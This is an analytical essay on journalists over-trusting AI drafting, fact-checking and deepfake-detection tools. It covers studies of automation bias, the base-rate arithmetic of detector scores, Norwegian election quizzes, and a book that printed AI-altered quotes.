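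In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) observed what five journalism students did with AI drafts over 14 weeks. The students used ReelFramer, which uses GPT-4 to turn a news article into a script for a short, playful TikTok video. In one video, a character representing a school district talks to another representing the teachers' union. Each student aimed to make one video a week, and one of the researchers acted as their editor. The students made 26 videos, and the editor published 16.

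The students rewrote "about half" of a typical AI script, but the first versions of their videos still had 15 major problems, defined as those that required reshooting the whole video. The editor traced 11 of these to the tool, along with 15 of the 19 minor problems. Few of the problems were false statements. The most common major problem was a tone so positive that the video sounded like an advertisement, and others included scripts that were too long or had too few facts. One minor problem was the phrase "a little bird told me", which students kept despite being trained to say where their information comes from. When the editor asked students why they had kept such lines, they typically replied, "I guess it seemed OK."

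The students had to speak these lines on camera, so careless skimming can't be the whole explanation.

The error counts don't show that the tool's scripts had more faults than the students' own. Students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos (77%), and the editor traced 76% of all the problems to it. The study also didn't count the bad lines that students removed, so it can't give an over-reliance rate.

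The students did catch the worst failures. When ReelFramer produced a "quirky" script about domestic violence, the student rejected it and wrote her own. Wang and colleagues conclude that people generally adopt an AI's solution unless it is obviously flawed, and put their own creativity into the parts it leaves unfinished. That fits the idea that a first draft influences what the writer ends up with, but the study didn't test this by comparing students who covered the same story with and without a draft. Working without the tool wasn't always safer, either. One student made three videos that way, and the editor found that all three scripts lacked essential information.

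### Two professionals and a phrase that meant nothing

In summer 2024 the same researchers recruited professional journalists, and two reporters from local television stations in the United States each made three videos over four weeks. AI introduced four of their six major errors and five of their eight minor ones. One script contained the line "How about I come and start training my own railings?" The editor wondered whether "training railings" was a local expression. It was not, and the journalist explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

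The journalist came across a phrase that made no sense and assumed they didn't know enough to understand it, which is a small example of automation bias.

Two people can't show how common this is. Twelve journalists filled in the recruitment form, four came to at least one training session and only two finished a video, so the pair may be unusually keen on AI. They were also new to this kind of video and may have trusted the tool more than their own judgment of the format. Both used ReelFramer for every video, which gave them few chances to make scripting errors of their own, so the "four of six" figure is weak evidence of whether AI made their work worse. Both also knew that an editor would watch the video before anyone else did.

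One example from the pair is enough to show that professional experience doesn't make a journalist immune. They also learned quickly, since neither needed any changes by the third video. The students' progress was less even. One needed no changes by her fifth video, while another had to reshoot his third, fourth and fifth.

### Deadline pressure

Sorrentino and colleagues argue that deadlines and overload push journalists towards mental shortcuts, such as treating fluent text as expert text. They add that some newsrooms pressure staff to use the tools for efficiency, and they cite studies of journalists who followed an algorithm's preferences despite knowing it was unreliable.

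Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested the effect of time pressure. They gave about half of 485 participants 30 seconds for each question and the rest as long as they liked. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But the hurried group did not lean on AI more than the other group. They opened the AI chat for 49.9% of the questions, against 53.9% in the other group, and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, against 74.6%.

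Time pressure seems to have made it harder for people to correct the chatbot's mistakes. When people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with a 30-second limit found the right answer only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without the limit. They were about as suspicious as everyone else but had no time to act on their suspicion, and more of them rejected the AI's answer and then gave another wrong one.

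Shaw and Nave also pooled the data from all their experiments and concluded that time pressure made people more likely to accept wrong answers. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no effect to nearly ten times the odds of accepting one.

A 30-second limit doesn't closely reproduce a newspaper deadline. A reporter with ten minutes left can play part of a recording, but she may not have time to reach a councillor who is in a meeting. If the experiment is a guide, giving her time to check will help more than telling her to be more sceptical. But deadlines can't fully explain why people accept wrong text, because the students often had a week to make a video and still filmed "a little bird told me".

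### What payment and feedback changed

Paying people for accuracy helped only a little in the film quiz. In the fourth experiment, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy, compared with 5.27 when they weren't. They also got more questions right, as the table above shows, but they still rarely declined to answer.

They should have declined far more often. Under the payment rule, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earned, on average,

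$$0.10p - 0.10(1-p) = 0.10(2p-1)$$

dollars, so answering was worthwhile only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. In the fifth experiment, paid participants who saw the AI's answers got 14% right and declined 7%, which leaves 79% wrong. At those rates, six questions lose about 39 cents. Paid participants without AI would lose only about 4 cents.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that got neither payment nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

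Wrong advice still did harm. The paid group got 64.2% right on a question without AI, but only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong.

Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects. Feedback probably mattered, since payment alone achieved less in the film quiz, but the tasks and the sums of money were different. If feedback is what helps, that is a problem for newsrooms, because journalists seldom get it so quickly. The false Poilievre quote, for example, stayed uncorrected for more than two weeks. If nobody questions a reporter's overstated summary, the reporter gets no feedback and may take the silence as a sign that the tool works.

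### From quiz players to reporters

The quiz participants came from a university's laboratory pool and an online panel, and had no byline, interview notes or editor. A participant in the film quiz stood to lose 10 cents for a wrong answer, while Edwards lost his job. Higher stakes should make reporters more careful than the people in these experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues cite some evidence for this, a study from 2000 in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids.

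Having sources helps less than one might expect. Shaw and Nave's participants could also check the chatbot's answers. Anyone who doubted that the ball cost 10 cents could add up the prices, which takes less time than finding a passage in a recording. Yet most of those who opened the chat and got a wrong answer still submitted it. The film quiz is closer to the situation of a reporter without a source, since participants couldn't check the colour of a uniform from anything on the screen. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked it up elsewhere.

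The experiments also used far less accurate tools than most newsrooms would tolerate. The AI was wrong about half the time in one set and almost always in the other. A better tool would make fewer errors, but reporters would also have less reason to keep checking for them. Neither set tested people over months of mostly correct output, when complacency would set in.

Skilled professionals can also accept convincing but wrong text. Besides the two television journalists, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On difficult tasks, those using ChatGPT were about 20% less likely to make the correct recommendation, and many went wrong because its analysis was convincing. Consultants aren't reporters, but professionals doing consultancy-style work are more comparable to journalists than people taking a film quiz are.

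The quiz percentages can't be applied to journalists, but the direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in two quite different quizzes and persisted when participants were paid for accuracy. The rise in confidence may do more harm in a newsroom than the fall in accuracy, because a reporter decides whether to check the recording partly by how sure she already feels.

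## Over-trust in fact-checking and deepfake detection tools

A checking tool gives a reporter a verdict rather than a draft to work on, and that verdict can end her inquiry. Suppose an anonymous account emails the reporter on the swimming pool story a 40-second video in which the council leader appears to tell a friend that he has promised the site to a developer. It might be a deepfake, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they didn't. She uploads it to a detection tool, gets a score of 92% for "AI-generated", and deletes the email.

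If the video was real, the town has lost an important story and will probably never know. Readers can catch a false quotation in print, as one did at the New York Times, but they can't catch a mistake that kept an article from running. The reporter also has little to check the detector's score against. She could compare an AI summary with her recording, but she probably used the detector because she had nothing to compare the video with.

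Verdicts on factual claims are easier to question. Sorrentino and colleagues list several tools, including software from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, that compares claims with official statistics. An editor can look up the same statistics. But even a correct verdict can end an inquiry too early. If a council leader says that visits to the pool fell by a fifth last year, a tool may confirm the figure, and the reporter may never learn that the pool closed for ten weeks of repairs. People also accept wrong verdicts even when the evidence is in front of them, as many participants did in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

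### What a detector's score means

Developers train most detectors to tell known real files from known AI-made ones. The score for a new file reflects how closely it resembles one group or the other. A score of 92% therefore means that the video looks a lot like the fakes in the training data. It doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the video is fake, because the program doesn't take into account who sent it or how common fakes are among videos of this kind.

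Some detection tools give a mixed result, such as "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial". Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) points out that such a result doesn't identify the altered parts or show whether the changes affect the meaning. A reporter might dismiss a genuine photograph as fake when the photographer had only used AI software to correct its colours.

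Poor light and heavy compression can make a deepfake detector's score unreliable, according to Saniat "John" Javid Sohrawardi, who helped develop DeFake, a detector for journalists, in the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*. Compression shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, which is often where generators leave traces. A video forwarded through several messaging apps may have lost much of that detail before it reaches a newsroom, and dark footage has less usable detail to begin with.

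Detectors can also miss fakes from unfamiliar generators, which may not contain the patterns the detectors learned. The Columbia Journalism Review guide cites a 2023 review of audio detectors, most of which did very well on material like their training data and much worse on anything else. One detector trained on celebrities' faces was much less effective on other people, according to CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*, which describes tests by Australia's national science agency and a South Korean university. This is a problem for local papers, because few developers train their tools on footage of council leaders. ACS's *Deepfake detectors don't work in the real world* reports that detection rates in the same research ranged from 39% to 69% for material found online, averaging about 55%.

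Those tests are more than a year old, and both detectors and generators have changed since. The human rights group WITNESS tested several online detectors in February 2024 and warned that a tool might miss a type of manipulation at one time and spot it later, as the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* explains. A colleague's good experience with a detector last year is therefore a poor guide to how well it works today. Most online tools also disclose too little about their development for a reporter to judge the results, according to the version of the article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

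General chatbots can be a poor substitute for a detector. For The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, reporters generated a lifelike image with ChatGPT and showed it to a range of tools. Many of the detectors quickly identified it as AI-generated, but ChatGPT did not.

Even a perfect detector would only establish whether AI had made or altered a file. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, some of the supposed war footage online was old, showed unrelated conflicts, or came from military-themed video games such as War Thunder, according to The Verge's *How the experts figure out what's real in the age of deepfakes*. A detector could correctly classify an old video as real, but a reporter could still publish it with the wrong country in the caption.

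### How many flagged videos are fake

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 videos, of which 50 are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real videos.

| | Tool flags it | Tool passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fake** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Real** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged videos, or 32%, are fake. The reporter needs this figure rather than the tool's 90% detection rate, which is the share of fakes that it flags. Most of the flagged videos are real because the tool wrongly flags 10% of real videos, and there are far more real videos than fakes.

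Let $b$ be the share of videos that are fake (the base rate), $s$ the share of fakes that the tool flags, and $f$ the share of real videos that it wrongly flags. Then

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that the video is fake from 5% to 32%, which justifies checking the video further but not deleting it.

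A flagged video is much more likely to be fake if it comes from an account with a history of posting fakes. If half of that account's videos are fake, 90% of the flagged ones will be fake. A pass is less reassuring, though, because one in ten of the videos that pass will be fake, compared with 5 in 860 in the table. The reporter needs some idea of where a video came from before she can interpret the score.

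A tool may also catch fewer than 90% of fakes. If it caught 55% and wrongly flagged 45% of real videos, only 6% of the flagged videos in this example would be fake, barely more than the 5% among all the videos.

Kristen Moore, a cybersecurity expert at CSIRO, recommends using several detectors and different kinds of data. If two tools had the error rates in the table and made their mistakes independently, 81% of the videos that both flagged would be fake. But their mistakes are likely to overlap, because the same compression can mislead both, and their developers may have used the same training data.

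### Dungeons & Deepfakes

In "Dungeons & Deepfakes", a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Mississippi and the Rochester Institute of Technology watched journalists use a detector called DeFake in a role-playing game modelled on Dungeons & Dragons. Each of the 24 US journalists faced an invented breaking news story with a video that might be fake, and chose how to verify it. They could question characters in the story, use other traditional methods or run the video through DeFake. In an early trial, described in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*, Sohrawardi ran the game over Zoom for a reporter who had to vet what would have been major news if true.

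The journalists generally began with traditional methods, such as contacting established sources, and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles, including a lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact. But a few relied too much on the tool, especially when its result matched their first impression. According to Columbia Journalism Review, this also happened when their other checks were inconclusive.

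A reporter who uses the detector only after her calls have gone unanswered has little other evidence to weigh against its result, so the detector has more influence than its small role in the process suggests. When the journalists did have evidence that contradicted the detector, the tool often made them less certain, and some became suspicious of other characters in the scenario.

Agreement between a detector and a reporter's first impression is weaker evidence than it may feel. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reports that a review of 56 studies put people's average accuracy at detecting deepfakes at 55.5%. If the reporter's first impression is right that often for both real and fake videos, and doesn't depend on the same clues as the tool, then in the 1,000-video example her suspicion would raise the chance that a flagged video is fake from 32% to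 about 37%.

Sohrawardi later reported on the exercise with journalists in the United States and Bangladesh. Time pressure, a story's impact and explicit suspicions about a video affected how they used the tool. He found both automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The two can look the same when the tool's result matches the reporter's view, but when it conflicts, a reporter with automation bias accepts the result and one with confirmation bias ignores it.

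In the role-play, professional journalists had to decide what to check and whether to publish, which is closer to newsroom work than the quizzes in the previous section. But the role-play can't show how often journalists in real newsrooms over-rely on such tools, because "a few" of 24 people is a small number, the stories were invented, and the researchers had built the detector themselves.

### Advice from ChatGPT, students and linguists

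Fu and Hanaki tested whether people give a machine's verdict more weight than a person's, though with text rather than video. In 2023 and 2024 they recruited 87 students at the University of Osaka and showed each one 30 short news articles in Japanese. People had written ten of the articles, GPT-2 (an OpenAI language model from 2019) had written ten, and the other ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written. They then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own.

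Fu and Hanaki measured reliance as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

On average, the students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and another student's advice a weight of 0.326. The weight is the fraction of the distance a student moved toward the advice, so a student who changed her answer from 40% to 60% after seeing advice of 80% gave it a weight of 0.5. Yet the advice was almost equally accurate, at 72.1% for ChatGPT and 71.9% for students. Accuracy is 100 minus the average distance from the true percentage, so answering 50% every time would have scored 60.3%.

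This is clear evidence that students preferred ChatGPT's advice, but weaker evidence that they over-relied on it. Their own first estimates were about as accurate as the advice, so a weight of 0.5 would have been reasonable. They gave ChatGPT's advice slightly more than that (0.592) and other students' advice much less (0.326). The students seem to have undervalued each other's advice more than they overvalued ChatGPT's.

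In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added advice from university linguists. This time the students gave the linguists' advice the most weight, 0.551, compared with 0.505 for ChatGPT's and 0.322 for advice from students in the earlier sessions. The linguists' estimates were somewhat less accurate than ChatGPT's, at 69.2% against 72.2%, though Fu and Hanaki caution against comparing the two figures because they had not paid the linguists for accuracy. The students couldn't see how accurate any of the advice was, so they probably favored the linguists' advice because of the title "expert".

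Students also gave ChatGPT less weight in 2025 than in the earlier sessions. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had changed, which is plausible, but the later sessions involved different students and asked about their beliefs before the task instead of after it. The result still shows that a preference for the machine can change. If a newsroom can put its reporters in touch with a forensic specialist, they may listen to the specialist over a detector.

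In another experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025), 158 students could bid up to 500 yen for help from either a detector based on GPT-4o or another participant. They initially bid an average of about 205 yen for the detector and about 98 yen for a person, but the detector improved their accuracy no more than a person did.

Articles containing text from GPT-4o were harder to judge. Students in the detector group ended with 67.7% accuracy on them, below the 72.5% they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Feedback on their performance didn't correct the preference. Average bids did not change significantly, and students offered the detector were more likely to raise their bids than those offered a person.

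### What the tools can add

Reporters' unaided judgment isn't a safe alternative to these tools. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that its 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish news texts written by people from those written by six language models. Their accuracy also fell after about 30 judgments in a row, whereas fatigue doesn't affect software. A detector is useful if it catches some fakes that a tired editor would miss, even if many of its flags are false.

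*GLTR* (2019) tested a tool that highlights words according to how predictable a language model finds them, which gives readers evidence to weigh for themselves instead of only a verdict. The 35 students in the study identified machine-written text correctly 54.2% of the time without the highlights and 72.3% with them. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone did the unaided round first and had a short tutorial before the second. The machine text was also much easier to detect than today's, since most of it came from GPT-2.

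Fu and Hanaki cite a 2022 study of deepfake videos in which people who saw a model's prediction did better than unaided people or the model alone. But their later paper also cites a review of 106 experiments, on many kinds of task, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Pairing a person with a detector does not guarantee a better result than using one alone.

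The gain in speed is easier to see. The Verification Plugin, a browser extension with more than 140,000 users, includes an assistant that takes a web address, extracts the text, images and metadata, and sends them to several analysis services. Collecting this information by hand could take a reporter much longer. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes how journalists and fact-checkers helped design the assistant. Many deepfake checkers lack such input from journalists, according to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*. Sorrentino and colleagues note that journalists often prefer familiar tools such as Google to in-house verification software that is hard to learn, so useful tools can go unused.

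### Using a verdict as one item of evidence

In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the research, newsroom verification combines a detector's score with checks on the source, the file's history and the surrounding facts. The DeFake team's book *Fake-Checking* takes a similar approach, according to University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026). For the video of the council leader, the reporter could proceed as follows:

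1. Write down what the video would have to prove for the story to run. Here, the leader must have said these words, and they must refer to the pool.
2. Trace the source. Find the earliest copy, ask the sender who filmed it and how they got it, and request the original file, which will also give a detector more detail to work with.
3. Check the context. Identify the room and the date, look for other people who were there, search for older copies, and ask the leader and the developer for comment.
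4. Look for provenance, a record of where the file came from and how it has changed. Some files carry Content Credentials, a standard form of this record. They can support a file's history, but their absence proves little, and an authentic file can still have a misleading caption.
5. Run the detector on the best available copy. Note the tool, version, date and score, and check whether its maker claims that it works on this kind of footage.
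6. Compare the results, and explain any conflict before deciding. Neither a flag nor a pass should settle the matter alone.

Putting the detector fifth means the reporter has some evidence of her own before she sees a score. A study cited by Fu and Hanaki supports this order, because doctors performed best when they received AI advice after making their initial diagnosis. The reporter may still stop checking once the score matches her findings, as a few of the journalists in the role-play did, so she should finish the source and context checks regardless. On a breaking story, she may reasonably run the detector first to decide which videos deserve attention, as long as she doesn't discard the others on the score alone.

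Ordinary reporting can settle some cases faster than forensic analysis. Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) recounts how the local fire department publicly debunked a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that had spread on X. Sohrawardi argues that journalists can verify any information from its context without a detector, though it will take longer. That seems too optimistic for a private conversation with no other witnesses.

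Reporters also have to decide what to do when the evidence remains inconclusive. A detector that wrongly flags a real video can help a politician who wants to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit that researchers call the liar's dividend. But reporting on an unverified recording can also do harm. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Several local outlets said it was unverified, but many reporters still went to interview parents about it, and the principal received death threats. An employee had made the recording with voice-cloning software. The police called in two forensics experts and FBI consultants to establish its origin. A local reporter with an online detector could hardly have settled the question by deadline, but she could have held the story and kept investigating.

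## When human review catches errors and when it fails

To guard against over-reliance, most newsrooms require a person to check AI-assisted copy before publication. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) cites an analysis of newsroom AI guidelines from 17 countries, almost all of which require human supervision. The rule is sensible, but a newsroom can follow it and still assign the check to someone who has no way of finding the errors.

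### The usual argument

The reasoning behind the rule runs roughly as follows:

1. A journalist reads every AI-assisted item before publication.
2. Journalists have learned to doubt what they read.
3. So they catch the errors.

Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed managers at four Norwegian news organisations. The AI manager at the tabloid Dagbladet said that reporters had to know the story they put into the tool and carefully review everything that came out. He added that in journalism "source criticism should be part of the spinal cord". He expected some mistakes while the newsroom was experimenting, so he didn't think reviewers would catch everything, but he clearly expected them to catch most errors.

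Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false. Suppose the reporter on the swimming pool story reads "The council will close the pool" in an AI summary, and reads it sceptically. The sentence is plausible and in the right style. Its only fault is that the council leader said "may have to", and she can't see that by looking harder at the sentence. To get from reading to catching, the argument needs at least four more premises:

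- She has enough time to check the item as well as read it.
- She knows enough about the subject, from somewhere other than the tool, to notice when something is off.
- She can get at the source, such as the recording or the budget report.
- She doesn't check the output by asking the same AI.

Knowledge of a subject can partly make up for a lack of sources, and sources for a lack of knowledge. A reporter who has covered the council for ten years may already know that the closure depends on a county grant, and one who started last week can check the recording. Both need enough time to review the draft.

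### A quiz that millions of voters used

Reisjå and Løvlie followed the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the tabloids VG and Dagbladet through Norway's parliamentary election of September 2025. They held 13 interviews with nine people between January and November. They interviewed the four managers in charge of AI both before and after the election. The other five people were journalists who worked on the party selection quizzes, which use policy questions to show voters which parties agree with them most. People completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times and VG's 2.2 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

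The researchers chose an election because newsrooms should be at their most careful then. If errors slip through during a campaign, they probably slip through at other times too. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because an election also stretches a newsroom, and experienced political reporters are busy with work other than writing a quiz.

This seems to be what happened at TV2, which gave its quiz to a student intern. She had political experience, but not as a journalist, and she understood that TV2 wanted its senior political reporters for other work. She was trained to assess AI output critically, and she had access to the sources because one of her two tools, Google's NotebookLM, gave clear references to the party programmes. The quiz still had four or five errors, which she blamed on not checking properly or on a mistake over a definition.

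She said she asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong to her, but not always when it looked right. She would have preferred to do the work by hand, but she didn't have the time.

Many reporters in her position would do the same, and it's a reasonable way to spend limited time. But it limits what review can catch. If six in ten of a tool's errors look odd to the reviewer, she will miss the other four however well she follows up. Telling her to be more sceptical might help her catch a little more, but knowing more about tax policy would probably help more.

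A colleague caught another error, in a question about tax policy. The AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use to argue against it. The intern hadn't noticed that the phrase tilted the question to the right. When she circulated the quiz for comments, an economics journalist told her that the term was controversial, and she removed it. Comparing the question with the party programmes might not have revealed the problem, because a loaded phrase can come straight from a politician's own text, so a reviewer had to know how people use the phrase in the tax debate.

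Human review worked in this case, although the person who wrote the question didn't know enough to check it. Reisjå and Løvlie point out that its success depended on the economics journalist having time to read the quiz, the intern trusting the advice, and TV2 still employing someone who knew the subject.

The quiz maker at NRK was the most experienced of those interviewed, and he used AI the least. He had planned to rely heavily on NRK's in-house version of an OpenAI model to translate his own text and navigate the party programmes. He gave up that plan because the model made errors, some of them serious, and correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had added more parties and questions to the quiz, expecting AI to speed up the work, which left him with what he called "an insane amount of work".

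Experience may protect against over-reliance, since the quiz makers at the other three organisations were new to the task and had little background in political journalism. But the NRK journalist also had a different tool and a larger quiz, and he is only one person. The interviews don't include an error rate for anyone. Nobody recorded how many answers the intern received, how many wrong ones she caught, or how many mistakes earlier quizzes contained when journalists made them by hand. Reisjå is also an NRK journalist, on study leave during the research, and used to work for VG. These ties gave her good access but may have biased the findings. Løvlie has no connection to the people interviewed.

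### Reading takes less time than checking

NRK also hoped to use AI to look for misleading narratives and attempts at foreign influence on TikTok. It had about 10,000 videos, far too many for its staff to watch. An AI tool could have fact-checked them all, but NRK's AI manager said someone would then have had to go through 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks, which was not feasible either. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person more than 20 working weeks.

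NRK cut the project down to videos by parliamentary candidates and looked at which got the most engagement. The newsroom dropped the work it didn't have time to review, so nothing went wrong, but it may have missed a story about foreign influence.

Other publishers have let output grow. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. He estimated the reporter's output at around 20,000 words a day, most of it rewritten from other sources. In an eight-hour day, 52 articles leave

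$$\frac{8 \times 60}{52} \approx 9.2$$

minutes for each. The average article would be about 385 words long, which takes perhaps two minutes to read. In the other seven minutes, the reporter has to choose the story, run the tool, fix the draft and publish it. A quick comparison with a single press release might just fit, but a phone call wouldn't. The articles range from dog breeds to cybersecurity and drug research, so the reporter can't know most of the subjects well enough to spot a mistake without looking things up.

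The arithmetic shows that one person working normal hours could not both produce these articles and check them with any care. It assumes an eight-hour day, though, and other people at Quartz may review some of the articles. Waugh also doesn't report how many contain errors.

Keeping articles short doesn't prevent errors by itself. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes a trial in which the Daily Beast used AI to write its "cheats", summaries of about 150 words. An error got through despite the site's guardrails.

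### Better tools, more errors in print

Better AI tools make fewer errors, but they also make it easier to publish more, and the extra volume can outweigh the improvement. Suppose a newsroom that publishes 200 AI-assisted items a month buys a tool that makes half as many errors per item, and uses it to publish 800. The drafts now contain twice as many errors in total, and the same reviewers have a quarter of the time for each item, so they catch a smaller share of the errors.

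| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Items a month | 200 | 800 |
| Share with an error | 5% | 2.5% |
| Items with an error | 10 | 20 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
| **Faulty items published** | **2** | **10** |

If $n$ is the number of items, $e$ the share with an error and $d$ the share of faulty items that reviewers catch, the number of faulty items published is

$$n \times e \times (1-d)$$

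Volume has quadrupled, the error rate has halved, and the share of errors that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 50%. Together, these changes multiply published errors by five.

The percentages are invented, but even if reviewers still caught 80% of the errors, the newsroom would publish four faulty items instead of two. To keep the number at two, they would have to catch 90% with a quarter of the time for each item. If reviewing 200 items properly took 20 hours, reviewing 800 in the same time would leave 90 seconds for each.

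The newsroom might not notice the increase in errors, because the share of published items with an error has risen only from 1% to 1.25%. But output has quadrupled, so there are now five times as many faulty items, and more people are misquoted or misdescribed. Errors have also become rarer in the copy that reviewers read, falling from one item in 20 to one in 40, which encourages complacency.

Human review would catch more errors if newsrooms spent the time AI tools save on checking, but the Norwegian interviews suggest that some of it goes elsewhere. Dagbladet has a tool that turns another outlet's article into a draft in seconds, and its AI manager proudly gave examples of people who wrote three such stories in an evening alongside their main work. The Dagbladet journalist whom Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed said he spent the time saved on his own projects. Those projects may well be better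 journalism than rewriting other outlets' articles, but they don't give the rewritten stories a more careful review.

### Five rounds of editing and 26 bad quotes

More review time doesn't help if nobody spends it comparing the text with its sources. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a media nonprofit, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says the manuscript went through five editorial rounds over 15 months, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later found 26 quotes in the published book that failed verification.

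Rosenbaum's article partly defends the book, but independent evidence supports the article's main point. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reports more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotes in the sections the newspaper examined. Several of the people quoted told the Times what was wrong with the quotes. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and had said so in the acknowledgments.

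Five rounds sound like a lot of protection. Suppose each round had caught 80% of the bad quotes that were still in the text. For 26 to survive all five, the manuscript would have needed

$$\frac{26}{0.2^5} \approx 81{,}000$$

bad quotes to begin with. Even if each round caught only half, it would have started with 832, in a book with just over 400 citations. So the rounds can't have been five separate chances to catch the same errors.

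One explanation is that the editors all missed the same kind of error. Rosenbaum says they questioned him, challenged citations and removed obvious mistakes, such as dead links and quotes without a source. Some errors that sounded plausible stayed in. The TV2 intern had the same problem, with fewer people and less time. If every editor checks only what looks suspicious, a fifth editor will catch few errors that the first four missed.

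The other explanation is that some of the errors were introduced late. Rosenbaum says that AI "fixed" quotes during editing. If so, an editor could have checked a quote against its source and approved it in the second round, and an AI tool could have changed it before the fourth. Someone has to check the quotes after the last use of an AI tool on the text, even if an editor has already checked them.

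The faulty quotes also differ in how a reviewer could have caught them. Rosenbaum attributed two quotes to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, including the line that emotions "aren't just reactions to truth". Barrett told the Times that neither was in her book and that both were scientifically wrong, because she doesn't think emotions are reactions at all. Another researcher in her field might have questioned that line without opening the book. Expertise would have helped less with a quote attributed to Lee McIntyre, a philosopher who studies attacks on truth. Half of it was genuine, and McIntyre said that the ideas in the quotes the Times showed him fitted his work, so a reviewer would have had to look the quote up to catch the error.

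A third quote, from the journalism professor Meredith Broussard, was real, but she said it in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. A reviewer who found the words through a web search might have been satisfied, but would have had to check the cited book to catch the error.

A smaller case shows that catching an error can take little effort. Vels (2026), in *Three lessons IO's Editor-in-Chief learned from her AI colleague*, describes asking the AI writing assistant at her Dutch technology site for five European startups working on AI and energy consumption. She got a neat list and was almost ready to publish it, but she looked up all five companies first and found that two were European, two were American and one was Israeli.

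Vels checked every company on the list, including the two that turned out to be correct, without waiting for something to look wrong. Checking was easier because the list contained five separate claims that she could settle with a quick search. An overstated interpretation in a summary of a three-hour meeting is much harder to check, because the reporter first has to work out which passages it is based on.

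### When the checker uses AI too

The Dagbladet journalist checked his quiz by putting his questions to Claude and ChatGPT, comparing the answers, and double-checking the facts where they disagreed. This is better than trusting one tool, but it misses errors the two tools share.

Suppose Claude and ChatGPT answer the same 100 questions about Norwegian party programmes. Each gets five wrong, including three on which they give the same wrong answer. A journalist who compares their answers will see four disagreements, two caused by each tool. If he looks up all four, he will correct those errors but still publish the three that the tools share. If the tools never made the same mistake, he would publish none. How often they actually do so is unknown, but some overlap is likely, as with two deepfake detectors.

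Colleagues also checked his quiz before publication, but he didn't know whether they had used AI to do it. They might have pasted his questions into the same chatbot that helped him write them. The newsroom would then have appeared to have a writer, a second tool and a human reviewer, but the model that helped write the questions would also have done most of the checking.

When a reviewer uses an AI tool to check its own summary, the risk depends on what she gives it. If she pastes in only the summary and asks whether it is accurate, the model has nothing to compare it with, and whatever led it to produce a false sentence will probably lead it to accept that sentence. If she also pastes in the transcript and asks for the passage behind each claim, the tool can save her a lot of searching. She then reads the passages herself, so she is relying on the transcript rather than the model's answer.

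The quiz makers at NRK, VG and TV2 were sure that their content would have been the same without AI. The TV2 intern compared her tools to a complicated search engine, though she had got the "working capital" question from one of them. Only the Dagbladet journalist said he didn't know. His uncertainty seems more reasonable, because he had also used AI to help place the parties on a scale, which is closer to handing over a judgement than to looking up a fact.

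### The Catch-22 and deskilling

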